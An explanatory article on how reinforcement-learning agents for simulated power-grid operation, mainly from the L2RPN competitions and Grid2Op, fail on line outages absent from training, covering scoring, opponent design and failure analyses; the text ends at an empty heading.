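# How reinforcement-learned power grid operators fail on outages they have not seen

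## How a learned agent runs a simulated power grid

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the substations where local networks take over. People in a control centre watch it day and night and step in when a line is overloaded. Since 2019, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to do this job in simulation. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more.

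Most work on learned grid operators grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French transmission operator, Réseau de Transport d'Électricité (RTE), started in 2019. The better agents can keep a simulated grid running through difficult weeks. It is harder to say how they perform when a line fails that never failed during their training, which depends on the physics of the grid, the rules of the simulator and the competitions' scoring.

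### Why the loss of one line overloads others

An operator cannot send power from a chosen plant to a chosen town. Power spreads over every path between them, and a path with half the impedance (a line's opposition to alternating current) of another carries twice as much power. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), the white paper that introduced the problem to machine-learning researchers, explains this using resistance, which is simpler and gives the same general result.

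The heat produced in a line grows with the square of the current. Hot metal expands, so a line carrying too much current sags towards the ground, and electricity may jump the gap. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the 2003 North American blackout. Every line therefore has a thermal limit, the most power it can carry without overheating, and it is better to disconnect a line that stays above its limit than to let it sag. A line's loading is the ratio of its power flow to its thermal limit, and a loading above 1 is an overload.

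Disconnecting the line protects it, but the town at the far end still needs the same amount of power, which now flows through the remaining paths.

In this invented example, two plants at substation A produce 90 MW each, and a city at substation B consumes all 180 MW. Three lines connect A and B, each with a limit of 100 MW. Lines 1 and 3 have the same impedance, and line 2 has twice as much. The flows in megawatts are as follows.

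| Situation | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 72 | 36 | 72 |
| Line 3 fails | 120 | 60 | out |
| Line 3 out, substation A split | 90 | 90 | out |
| Line 3 out, 45 MW redispatched | 90 | 45 | out |

The failure of line 3 pushes line 1 to 120% of its limit. If nobody acts, line 1 disconnects too, line 2 has to carry all 180 MW, and it disconnects as well. The city loses its supply from A because of one fault, although lines 1 and 2 together could have carried the power.

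The third row shows a topology action, which switches a line on or off or changes which busbar a component connects to. A busbar is a metal bar inside a substation where lines, plants and loads connect, and a substation usually has more than one. The operator puts the first plant and line 1 on one busbar, and the second plant and line 2 on the other. Each plant can now send power over only one line, so each line carries 90 MW. The fourth row shows redispatching, a change in the planned output of generators. The plants at A produce 45 MW less, and a plant in the city makes up the difference.

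A contingency is the unplanned loss of a grid component, such as line 3. Operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. The example grid violates this rule even when all three lines are working, because losing line 3 would overload line 1. To comply, the operator would have to limit the transfer from A to B to 150 MW and pay for 30 MW from the city's own plant in every hour, even if no fault occurs.

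Neither remedy in the table restores N-1 security. After the split, losing line 1 disconnects a whole plant. After redispatching, it leaves line 2 carrying 135 MW. An action can clear the present overload but leave the grid exposed to the next contingency, and an agent that looks only at present flows has no basis for choosing between remedies according to that risk.

Kelly and colleagues rank the operator's remedies from cheapest to most expensive: switching lines, splitting or joining busbars, redispatching, and finally cutting off customers. The first two, called topology actions, cost almost nothing because they use existing equipment, but the right one is hard to find. The test grid in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) has only 14 substations, with 20 lines and 16 plants and loads. With two busbars per substation,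 there are 2<sup>56</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup>, ways to assign line ends, plants and loads to busbars. Many of these are equivalent or unusable, but no conventional optimiser searches such a large space in the minutes available during an overload.

Accounts differ on how much operators already use topology. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, call its use minimal. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* compares an optimiser with the measures that German planners chose for the day ahead, and finds that the planners already captured about 70% of the theoretical gain. Either way, a trained program is attractive because it is fast, since it has done its searching beforehand.

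### The control task as a decision process

Researchers model the task as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe problems that require repeated decisions. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities don't also depend on earlier states or actions.

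The simulation advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the agent observes the flow on every line, the output of every plant, the demand at every load, the current topology, and how long each disconnected line has been out. It can then change the topology, redispatch plants, do both, or do nothing. Later versions add batteries and curtailment, which means holding down wind or solar output. The version used at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 offered more than 70,000 discrete actions, along with production changes in 40 continuous dimensions, according to the organisers' retrospective, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021).

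The policy is the trained function, usually a neural network, that maps an observation to an action. Training adjusts it to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent is the whole controller: the policy together with the hand-written rules around it and, in most entries, a simulation check, which tries a proposed action in a power-flow simulator first.

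The reward used in training can differ from the competition score, and sometimes it should. In 2019 the score added up the spare capacity on all lines and counted an overloaded line as zero. A line at 101% of its limit therefore scored the same as a line at 150%, so a program trained on that score would get no signal about whether it was making an overload better or worse. Marot and colleagues report in their account of that first competition that one of the successful teams replaced the score with its own reward, which penalised overloads heavily.

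The agent does not control demand, wind or sunshine, which follow prepared time series, or line failures, which enter through the transition function. The policy learns from the transitions produced in training, so if a certain line never fails there, no reward has corrected the policy's response to losing it. When that line does fail, the policy extrapolates from other situations. Its response may be good, but the training score doesn't measure that.

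An episode is one run through a scenario, and it ends when the scenario is complete or the grid fails. Survival time is the number of steps before a blackout. The 2019 test scenarios lasted one to three days, and those at NeurIPS 2020 lasted a week, or 2,016 steps. De Jong and colleagues split 28-day scenarios into single days because a day is closer to a real operating period and because returning to the standard topology daily helps the agent. Survival figures from different papers can therefore cover very different lengths of time, and an agent will look better when scored on the percentage of days it survives than on the percentage of months.

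### The rules of Grid2Op

An agent cannot train by trial and error on a real grid, so RTE provides Grid2Op, an open-source Python package used in every L2RPN competition since 2020. Grid2Op reads the time series, applies the agent's action if the rules permit it, and calls a power-flow program to compute the new flows. By default it solves the full alternating-current equations, but a faster linear approximation is available for early training.

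Grid2Op disconnects a line that has been above its limit for more than a set number of consecutive steps. It also disconnects a line immediately if the flow passes a higher threshold, such as twice the limit. Grid2Op's documentation page *Parameters* lists two steps as the default tolerance. With that default, the agent in the example above has two steps to deal with line 1 after the loss of line 3.

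The agent cannot do much in those two steps. The default rules let it reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step. A line that the simulator has disconnected for overload stays out for ten steps, or 50 minutes. A cooldown can also bar the agent from acting again on the same line or substation. The default cooldown is zero, but the competitions set their own values. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022), which covers the 2021 edition, mentions a wait of 15 minutes before a second action on the same equipment and, as an example, a full day before an agent may reconnect a line after an incident. An agent tuned to 50-minute outages faces longer ones under rules like these, so published results should include the settings.

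The simulator handles voltage and the balance between production and demand, leaving the agent to manage line loadings. An episode ends when a load or plant is disconnected. The rules alone require less than N-1 security. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), describes them as an N-0 setting, in which the agent has to keep the current grid within limits but need not prepare for a failure. The agent has a reason to prepare when the test environment includes an opponent, which disconnects lines by a fixed random rule. Without an opponent, a high score is little evidence of how well the agent handles contingencies.

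### The competitions from 2019 to 2023

The L2RPN series became harder in stages and did not include line failures at first. Van der Sar and colleagues trace the editions as follows, each named in the first column after the conference or university behind it.

| Edition | What the agents faced | Winning approach |
|---|---|---|
| IJCNN 2019 | 14 substations; topology actions only; no maintenance or line failures | Deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action |
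| WCCI 2020 | 36 substations, about 65,000 actions, planned maintenance | An actor-critic method on a graph neural network |
| NeurIPS 2020 | Redispatching allowed; one track with an opponent, one with changing energy mixes on 118 substations | A policy network that proposes actions, trained by evolutionary search |
| ICAPS 2021 | 36 substations, an opponent, and alarms to a human operator | Rules combined with the 2020 winner's policy network |
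| WCCI 2022 | A mix with 40% renewables, and batteries | AlphaZero, a tree-search method first known from board games |
| TU Delft 2023 | The 2022 task again | A policy trained in stages of rising difficulty, with an optimiser for redispatching |

Van der Sar and colleagues, who published their survey in May 2025, list no edition after 2023.

The organisers left outages out of the 2019 competition because, as Marot and colleagues explain, most of them would have made the task impossible on so small a grid. Only three teams, all with learned agents, finished all ten secret test scenarios. The organisers then ran the leading agents on a larger batch of month-long scenarios from the training data, and every agent failed on several, even though no line had been taken out. These longer runs under familiar conditions exposed instabilities that the ten short tests had missed.

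The NeurIPS 2020 edition of the competition is the most relevant to outages. It had more than 300 participants and two tracks. In the robustness track, an opponent attacked lines on the 36-substation grid. In the adaptability track, participants trained their agents on several known generation mixes, with renewable shares between 10% and 30%, and were tested on unknown mixes from the same range. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.26 points for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability.

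The 2021 edition added a second task. An agent could raise an alarm when it was likely to fail and name the part of the grid where the problem was. Each alarm used some of a limited budget that represented the operator's attention, which discouraged constant warnings. Alarms made up 30% of the final score and operating cost the other 70%, so the 2021 totals cannot be compared with those of 2020.

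In most of the strong agents, a trained policy is one component among several, so its contribution has to be measured separately from the agent's leaderboard rank. Some agents have also ranked highly without learning. In the 2020 adaptability track, second place went to an expert system that simulated a list of 200 topology actions. In 2022, the second- and third-placed entries used no learned policy, and the runners-up had tried reinforcement learning but failed to improve on their search.

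### How to read a NeurIPS 2020 score

The NeurIPS 2020 score converts the cumulative cost of running the grid in a scenario to a scale with four fixed points. An agent that causes a blackout at the very start gets -100. An agent that matches the do-nothing baseline, which takes no action throughout, gets 0. An agent that completes the scenario gets 80, and one that also saves a further 20% of the operating cost gets 100.

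The leaderboard score is the average over 24 weeks, two from each month of the year. Marot and colleagues chose the weeks to represent the problems operators face, such as high demand or high renewable output. They also limited computing time to 30 minutes and gave a score of -100 to agents that exceeded it. The limit rules out exhaustive simulation at every step, so the score depends partly on the agent's speed.

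A score of zero means that the agent did as well as leaving the grid alone, not that the grid collapsed immediately. Leaving the grid alone is often a reasonable policy. De Jong and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent got through 59.8% of days on the 14-substation grid with no outages. An agent's score for the week is negative if its own switching causes a blackout sooner than inaction would have.

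The average also does not show how an agent fails. Baidu's 59.26 was far ahead of the 46.89 in second place and the roughly 25 scored by the organisers' own expert system, but an agent could average 60 in very different ways. It could complete 18 of the 24 weeks at 80 points each and do no better than inaction in the other six, or it could score 60 every week without completing any. The average does not identify the line whose loss ended an episode either, so only results broken down by outage can show whether an agent copes with a failure it has not seen.

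### Use in real control rooms

As of October 2026, no transmission operator appears to let a learned agent act on a live grid without human approval, but the evidence is only that none has announced it, which does not rule out an unpublished trial. The closest real-world tools advise operators and search by calculation instead of using a learned policy. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a tool from the Dutch operator TenneT that recommends topology actions for the next day or later the same day. De Jong and colleagues class it as a day-ahead tool because its load-flow calculations take too long for anything faster, and they put its scope at eight substations. Its developers have proposed using machine learning to speed it up. More recent TenneT work, described by Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective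 Transmission Topology Planning*, still plans the day ahead without a learned policy, using exact enumeration and an evolutionary search. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) consider real-time topology optimisation impractical for operators and propose that they choose a small set of topologies in advance. The German research project *InnOpTEM* found that operators must still check proposed topologies extensively, for instance for short-circuit currents and busbar faults. Even the 2022 competition winners, in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), suggested day-ahead planning and lists of candidate actions as the practical uses for their agent. The US federal government is funding AI tools that support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in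 *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Grid operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, but those tasks differ from deciding how power should flow after a line is lost.

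## When a failure counts as brittleness

Brittleness is the loss of performance caused by unfamiliarity, so an agent is brittle towards an outage if it does worse than it would have done after training on that outage. An agent can also black out a simulated grid for other reasons. The outage may be so severe that any controller would struggle, or the rules may allow no action that saves the grid. The agent may also make a kind of mistake that it makes on well-practised outages too.

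Prediction models raise the same problem. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts whether people have a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it is right 70% of the time there but only 61% of the time in Maryland. The paper divides such a drop among three causes. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people whose employment the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia. People with the same characteristics may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia. Maryland may also have kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data. On a grid, the counterparts would be a test set with more winter evenings, a simulator in which the same action has different consequences, and the loss of a line that never failed in training.

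Only the loss of the new line involves unfamiliarity, and the calculation by Cai and colleagues does not isolate its effect. They subtract the model's error on cases common to both places from its error on the new cases. If the new cases are hard for every model, the difference will be large even if unfamiliarity plays no part. Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity requires comparing the model with a second agent that has trained on the new cases.

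### The comparison that would show it

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides terms for describing such tests. A context is whatever distinguishes one version of a task from another and stays fixed for a whole episode. For a planned outage, the context is the line that is out. If an opponent attacks lines at random during the episode, the context is better defined as the list of lines it may disconnect. The generalisation gap is performance on the training contexts minus performance on the test contexts. A gap of zero can be meaningless, because a policy that acts at random also has a gap of about zero.

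The gap is even harder to interpret on a grid, where some lines matter much more than others. Let $K$ be the outages used in training and $U$ the outages withheld from it. Let $J(\pi, X)$ be the share of scenarios that policy $\pi$ survives under outages from set $X$. If $\pi_K$ trained on $K$ alone and $\pi_{KU}$ trained on both sets, then

$$J(\pi_K,K)-J(\pi_K,U)=\underbrace{J(\pi_K,K)-J(\pi_{KU},U)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_{KU},U)-J(\pi_K,U)}_{\text{brittleness}}.$$

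Suppose $\pi_K$ survives 80% of scenarios under both the training and the withheld outages, so the gap is zero. If $\pi_{KU}$ survives 90% under the withheld outages, unfamiliarity has lowered $\pi_K$'s survival rate there by ten points. The gap is still zero because the withheld outages were easier, which offset the loss. Withheld outages can be easier in practice. In the matched comparison by de Jong and colleagues, a do-nothing agent completed more days under the withheld outages than under the training ones.

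The two policies must share everything else, including the network design, amount of training, hand-written rules and scenarios. Agents from different teams don't meet this condition. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) compared competition agents that had trained with an opponent to one that had not. They acknowledged that they could not draw a firm conclusion from a single strong agent without such training.

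A closer match comes from a related task, optimal power flow, which is finding the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) compared models trained only on the intact grid with models trained on single outages, testing both on the same outages. The models without outage training stayed within 3% of the optimal cost on two datasets. On a third, the error reached 6.9% for the 118-substation grid, where the data differed most from the training data. The number of missing lines was the same, so that number alone is a poor measure of how unfamiliar a case is.

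Controllers that do not learn are useful for comparison. Running a do-nothing agent shows whether an outage requires any action. A search-based controller simulates candidate actions when a problem arises and picks the best. It is not trained, so it cannot fail because an outage was missing from its training. De Jong and colleagues used two search-based controllers. Their greedy agent minimises the highest line loading in the present grid, and their N-1 agent minimises the highest loading after the loss of any one further line. The results should depend on the cause of failure roughly as follows.

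| Cause of failure | Agent trained on the outage | Agent not trained on it | Search-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | Survives | Fails | Usually survives |
| Harder task | Does worse than usual | Does about equally badly | Does worse than usual |
| Infeasible scenario | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ordinary error | Sometimes fails | Fails about as often | Often survives |

Survival time suits this comparison better than the NeurIPS 2020 score. Marot and colleagues acknowledge in their retrospective on that competition that the score was sometimes too harsh near the do-nothing baseline, where an agent could lose up to 20 points over a few time steps.

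Infeasibility is the hardest of these causes to establish, because a search can fail if it leaves out the right kind of action. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* includes an "oracle" tree search over topology actions, which survived almost 77% of all steps. An agent that combined topology actions with redispatching survived 82%, so some of the situations in which the topology search failed were survivable with redispatching.

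For the 2019 competition, Marot and colleagues computed a reference with hindsight. They used the full scenario, including the future, to find the highest-scoring path through a set of topologies, and placed each agent on a scale from the do-nothing result to this oracle:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{do-nothing}}{\text{oracle}-\text{do-nothing}}.$$

An agent's shortfall on this scale does not measure brittleness either, because the oracle has access to future demand data that the agent lacks.

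One agent's failure is weak evidence that a scenario is infeasible. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020), an agent trained on a single scenario succeeded at least once on 965 of 1,000 scenarios and never on the other 35. Another agent, trained on the most heavily overloaded of those 35, then succeeded on it. This resembles the matched comparison, though for one scenario only. The standard of success was also generous, since the agent had between 14 and 40 attempts at each scenario and needed only one to work, whereas an operator gets one attempt.

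### Degrees of unfamiliarity

The mildest case is a known line that fails at a new time. In the NeurIPS 2020 robustness track, for example, Omnes and colleagues let the opponent attack only ten lines, all of which also went out for maintenance, so that the agents would already have dealt with losing them. The demand and topology at the moment of the attack could still be new.

The loss of a line that was never out in training is less familiar to an agent, but how much that matters depends on the grid. In the earlier example of three lines between substations A and B, suppose an agent has trained only on the loss of line 3. If line 2 fails, lines 1 and 3 carry 90 MW each, which is within their limits, so the agent can pass the test by doing nothing. If line 1 fails, line 3 carries 120 MW and the agent must reduce its load. The remedy is the mirror image of one the agent has practised, but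 a neural network that takes each line's flow as a separate input may not have learned the symmetry. Averaging the results for both outages would combine a test the agent can pass by doing nothing with one in which it has to act.

Outages of several lines at once differ more from what the agent saw in training. A grid with 20 lines has 20 single-line outages, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so training can cover every single-line outage and still leave out most combinations. The agent also can't simply combine what it has learned about each line. In the example, losing line 2 is harmless, and splitting substation A fixes the overload caused by losing line 3. With both lines out, line 1 has to carry all 180 MW and no topology action helps, so the agent would have to redispatch at least 80 MW.

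The case least like training is a grid that has already partly collapsed, where overloads have disconnected lines and some customers have no power. An agent trained in Grid2Op may have trained on the early steps of a cascade, but its episodes end at the first loss of supply, so its training doesn't cover what follows.

These degrees describe the outage, but the rest of the scenario can also be unfamiliar. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes interpolation, where test conditions lie within the limits of the training conditions, from extrapolation, where they lie outside. A test can involve interpolation in one respect and extrapolation in another, such as a new line outage at ordinary demand or a known outage at record demand. Record demand is a distribution shift in generation and demand. If a test changes both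 the demand and the line that is out, it cannot show which change caused the agent to fail.

Failing against a learned adversary is also different from failing on an unseen outage. The adversary targets the line whose loss would do the most damage at that moment, and the agent may have practised losing that line many times. The attack can succeed through severity and timing alone. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) compares one agent with and without training against an adversary, so it measures the benefit of practising against well-chosen attacks rather than the effect of leaving a line out of training.

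### The nine unfinished weeks of NeurIPS 2020

Of the 24 test weeks in the robustness track, there were nine that no agent finished. Marot and colleagues say that almost all of these fell in the winter months, when consumption is higher and the lines carry more power. Their list has six between November and February and the other three in March, April and October. The organisers examined the point where each run ended and judged what could have saved it.

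| Organisers' judgement | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Tough but feasible with topology actions alone | 4 |
| Feasible with redispatching as well | 3 |
| Nearly impossible without voltage control or cutting off customers | 2 |

The competition allowed redispatching, so by this count the agents had the means to survive seven of the nine weeks. The count is based on expert judgement. Marot and colleagues note that it is often hard to know in advance whether a scenario is feasible, and that the best agents help to show the limits afterwards. In the adaptability track, three unfinished scenarios also looked infeasible to them because the grid was already heavily overloaded at the start. Judging a run by its final moments can also mislead, because the agent's earlier actions helped to produce the grid's final state. Even if no action could have saved the grid by then, a better controller might have completed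 the week.

None of the nine failures is evidence of brittleness towards an unseen line, because the opponent attacked the same ten lines in training and in the test. The most unfamiliar outage it could cause was the loss of a known line at a new time. High winter demand suggests that the task was harder, and the failures in the seven feasible weeks could also be ordinary errors.

One team in the competition clearly lost points because of unfamiliar scenarios, rather than unfamiliar outages. Before the final test, teams could repeatedly submit agents to a hidden validation set and see how long they survived in each scenario. The team UN_aiGridOp scored ten points lower on the final test than on the validation set, although the organisers had drawn both sets from the same distribution. The organisers attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the team had tuned its agent too closely to the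 validation scenarios. Otherwise, the leading teams kept their order and scored about the same on both sets.

Marot and colleagues examined one of the nine weeks more closely. At six in the morning on 11 December, the opponent disconnected a very-high-voltage line that supplied much of the demand in one corner of the grid. The power moved to smaller lines nearby, overloading some and leaving others with little spare capacity, while consumption kept rising until ten o'clock. Baidu's winning agent was the only one to survive the attack. It carried out 20 actions in four hours, some in sequences of three to five, and reconfigured seven substations. Operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions, so the organisers call some of these sequences "super-human".

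A little later the opponent attacked again, and the agent failed. Marot and colleagues thought a human could most probably have solved this second problem, and concluded that such an agent is better suited to assisting an operator than to running the grid alone. But their own list counts this week as one of two that were nearly impossible, which is hard to reconcile with their view that a human could have solved it. If a human could have saved the grid, only one of the nine weeks was nearly impossible.

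Failing on the easier problem after managing the harder one does not by itself show that the agent was brittle. A problem that is easy for a person may be one that the agent never met in training, or one that it would have failed even after more practice. The final attack came from the list of ten known lines, but after 20 actions the grid may have been in a topology that the agent had rarely met. A researcher could check this by restarting the simulation just before the last attack, once with a search-based controller and once with a copy of the agent given extra training from similar states. Brittleness would be the likely explanation if both survived. If the retrained copy failed as often as the original, ordinary error would be more likely.

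### What 39,635 failures have in common

The largest published analysis of these agents' failures is *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, by Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024). They ran three agents on the 118-substation grid of the 2022 competition, using 1,662 week-long scenarios from its training environment. Each agent faced every scenario ten times with different random seeds, because attacks and other random events differ between runs.

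The first agent does nothing. The second, called Senior, switches substations when the highest line loading reaches 95%. It also reconnects lines and periodically returns the grid to its starting topology. The third, TopoAgent, extends Senior by acting earlier. According to *HUGO* (2024), when the highest loading is between 85% and 95%, it simulates a set of complete target topologies and moves towards one that would reduce the loading. None of the three redispatches generators.

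The do-nothing agent failed in 99% of its runs, Senior in 70% and TopoAgent in 69%. The scenarios came from the competition's training environment, so failure rates can be high even in familiar conditions.

Lehna and colleagues sorted the failures by comparing the grid at the start of each run with the grid one step before the blackout. They condensed 4,295 variables into 13 summary measures, such as the number of disconnected lines and altered substations, then grouped similar cases with a clustering algorithm. Five clusters fitted the data best. The percentages below are shares of each agent's failures.

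| Cluster | Do-nothing | Senior | TopoAgent | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology | 10% | 61% | 58% | 15,440 |
| Disconnected power lines | 56% | 12% | 12% | 12,009 |
| Decreased load | 26% | 19% | 22% | 9,092 |
| Increased flow on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% | 2,689 |
| Increased generation | 1% | 1% | 1% | 405 |

The two active agents reduced the number of failures with many disconnected lines from 9,225 for the do-nothing agent to about 1,400 each. Most of their failures were in a cluster where the topology had changed substantially. In that cluster, an average of 5.5 substations differed from their starting state, and the median run lasted 496 steps, or about 1.7 days of the seven. This does not prove that the switching caused the blackouts, since an agent that survives longer also has more time to switch. A tenth of the do-nothing agent's failures were in the same cluster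 although it never switches, so the cluster labels describe the typical final state of a group, not the cause of each failure.

In 4,057 failures, about a tenth of the total, the opponent disconnected the line between substations 21 and 22. The remaining lines in that area could not carry enough power to meet local demand, and the grid collapsed in fewer than three steps. The agents had no action that could prevent this, so these cases count as infeasible. Lehna and colleagues call the problem a design error in the environment. The other 35,578 failures cannot be divided among difficulty, ordinary error and brittleness, because the analysis does not separate outages the agents had trained on from those they had not.

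Lehna and colleagues also tried to predict failures. Half of their 189,563 observations came from moments of high loading that the grid survived, and the other half from one, three or five steps before a blackout. The best of five models, a set of decision trees built with a method called LightGBM, classified observations into these four groups correctly 82% of the time. It distinguished survival from failure 87% of the time, and did equally well on 6,036 observations from the competition's separate validation environment.

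The warning is less reliable when it comes early. For grids five steps, or 25 minutes, from a blackout, the model's average predicted probability of survival was still 38%, partly because a sudden attack can bring down a grid that looked safe. Of the 30 most informative inputs, 16 measured how long a particular line had been overloaded, so the model relies heavily on overloads that have already begun. Failures made up half of the test data but would be much rarer in operation, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

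Agents in the 2021 competition were already expected to raise such alarms themselves. Lehna and colleagues suggest using the predictor, instead of a fixed loading threshold, to decide when an agent should act. They also suggest extending the analysis to agents that redispatch. As of October 2026, no direct follow-up appears to have done either.

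## Training and testing on the same set of line outages

The robustness track of NeurIPS 2020 tested agents on outages they had already practised. According to CodaLab's competition page, *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the organisers showed participants the opponent that causes the outages and told them it would also appear in the hidden test scenarios. A good score therefore does not directly show how an agent would handle outages on other lines. The track is still relevant to unseen outages because it produced the best-known evidence that practising with outages makes an agent more robust in general.

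### How the opponent chose its attacks

Omnes and colleagues, who designed the opponent, wanted its attacks to be dangerous but spread fairly evenly across the lines. They argued that an even spread was more realistic and harder for participants to predict. These aims conflict because the most damaging attacks would tend to hit the same few lines.

The grid has 59 lines, and the opponent could disconnect any one of ten of them. It attacked once in each 24-hour period, at a uniformly random time. Each attack disconnected one line for four hours, during which the agent could not reconnect it. Each attack also used one unit of a budget that grew by a fixed amount at every step, and the opponent could attack only when it had at least one unit.

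The choice of line was random too, but weighted. If $\rho_i(t)$ is the loading of line $i$ at the moment of the attack and $\bar\rho_i$ is its average loading over time, the probability of attacking line $i$ is

$$p_i(t)=\frac{\rho_i(t)/\bar\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j(t)/\bar\rho_j}.$$

In this invented example, the opponent can attack three lines, P, Q and R.

| Line | Loading now | Average loading | Ratio | Chance of attack |
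|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 50% |
| R | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 20% |

Line Q is the most likely target because it is carrying two and a half times its usual load, even though line P is closest to its limit. If the odds depended only on loading, P would have a 45% chance of being attacked and Q only 25%, and the lines that are always busy would receive most of the attacks. Dividing each line's loading by its average spreads attacks more evenly over a long run, while still making a line more likely to be attacked when it carries more than usual.

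The rule doesn't account for how losing a line would affect the rest of the grid. In the earlier example of three lines between two substations, the flows keep the same proportions as demand changes, so all three ratios are equal. The opponent would therefore pick line 2 a third of the time, although losing it overloads nothing. A learned opponent could avoid such attacks. Omnes and colleagues considered training one, but they would have needed a range of reliable agents to train it against.

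Participants could train against far more attacks than the test contained. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) trained a later agent on data from the competition's starting kit, which covers 4,644,864 five-minute steps, or 16,128 days. At one attack a day, a single pass through that data without blackouts would include up to 16,128 attacks, or about 1,600 on each line. The 24 test weeks together had at most 168 attacks. Participants could also submit up to 20 agents a day to the validation set.

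The same ten lines also went out for maintenance, but maintenance is announced. The agent built by Chauhan and colleagues receives the time until the next maintenance and its duration as inputs, so it can prepare. The opponent's attacks differ mainly in that they come without warning and are more likely when the line is carrying a lot of power.

### Scores with and without the opponent

The WCCI 2020 competition, held earlier that year, used the same grid without an opponent. Omnes and colleagues ran four competition agents and two baselines in both settings. One baseline does nothing, and the other's only action is to reconnect lines when the rules allow it.

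| Agent | Built for | Without opponent | With opponent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu (winner) | NeurIPS 2020 | 71.21 | 61.05 | 10.16 |
| Huawei (second) | NeurIPS 2020 | 63.97 | 52.42 | 11.55 |
| State Grid of China (third) | NeurIPS 2020 | 73.73 | 45.00 | 28.73 |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI 2020 | 58.21 | 19.10 | 39.11 |
| Reconnection baseline | – | 25.75 | 10.76 | 14.99 |
| Do-nothing baseline | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

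The agent zenghsh3, one of the best at WCCI, trained without an opponent. Its score fell by two thirds when the opponent was added, while the score of Baidu's winning agent fell by a seventh. The three agents that had trained with the opponent also beat zenghsh3 when there were no attacks, so training with attacks does not seem to have harmed their ordinary performance.

Such practice could plausibly help by teaching an agent to leave spare capacity on the lines. Without attacks, the agent earns nothing for doing this because that capacity is never used. With an attack every day, a grid that is close to its limits soon collapses and the episode ends, so training favours actions that leave some margin. That margin could also help when some other line fails. In their retrospective, Marot and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that training with an opponent produced more robust and better-performing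 agents.

Omnes and colleagues were more cautious because they had only one strong agent without such training. The agents also differed in ways unrelated to the opponent. According to Marot and colleagues, Baidu's team was stuck at about 45 points, like its main rivals, until ten days before the end of the competition. It then switched to evolutionary search and gained about ten points. The opponent was the same before and after the switch, so those ten points came from the training method. The zenghsh3 agent also came from Baidu, but that does not make the two agents comparable.

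Other teams' results also weaken the link between training with the opponent and surviving it. State Grid's agent trained with the opponent and still lost almost 29 points. Omnes and colleagues point out that this agent had already failed one scenario without attacks, and that its high score without attacks came from low energy losses. Fifth place on the official leaderboard went to an expert system that simulated a limited list of actions instead of using a trained policy. It scored 41.38, more than twice zenghsh3's score under attack. Its developers knew the opponent and could tune their rules to it, but their result shows that an agent can withstand these attacks fairly well without being trained to.

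The scores with and without the opponent are not quite on the same scale either. The do-nothing agent's score is set to zero in each setting, but that agent probably fails sooner under attack, so a point may represent different amounts of survival in the two settings. Scenario length may also matter. Chauhan and colleagues describe the WCCI evaluation scenarios as three days long, whereas those at NeurIPS lasted a week and gave an agent more time to fail.

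The reruns also differ from the official results. Baidu's agent scored 59.26 on the leaderboard and 61.05 in the rerun, Huawei's scored 46.89 and 52.42, and State Grid's scored 44.62 and 45.00. Random attacks could account for some of this. Because two runs of what should be the same agent can differ by five points, small differences in these tables mean little, but zenghsh3's 39-point fall is far too large to dismiss this way.

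That fall still does not measure how brittle the agent is when it loses lines it has not seen out of service. WCCI 2020 included planned maintenance, so zenghsh3 had presumably trained with the ten lines out of service, but it had not trained for losing them without notice at busy times. The comparison suggests that an agent can do badly on a familiar line when the outage is unplanned, which raises concern about how it would cope with an unfamiliar one.

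### Preparing for an outage or repairing the damage

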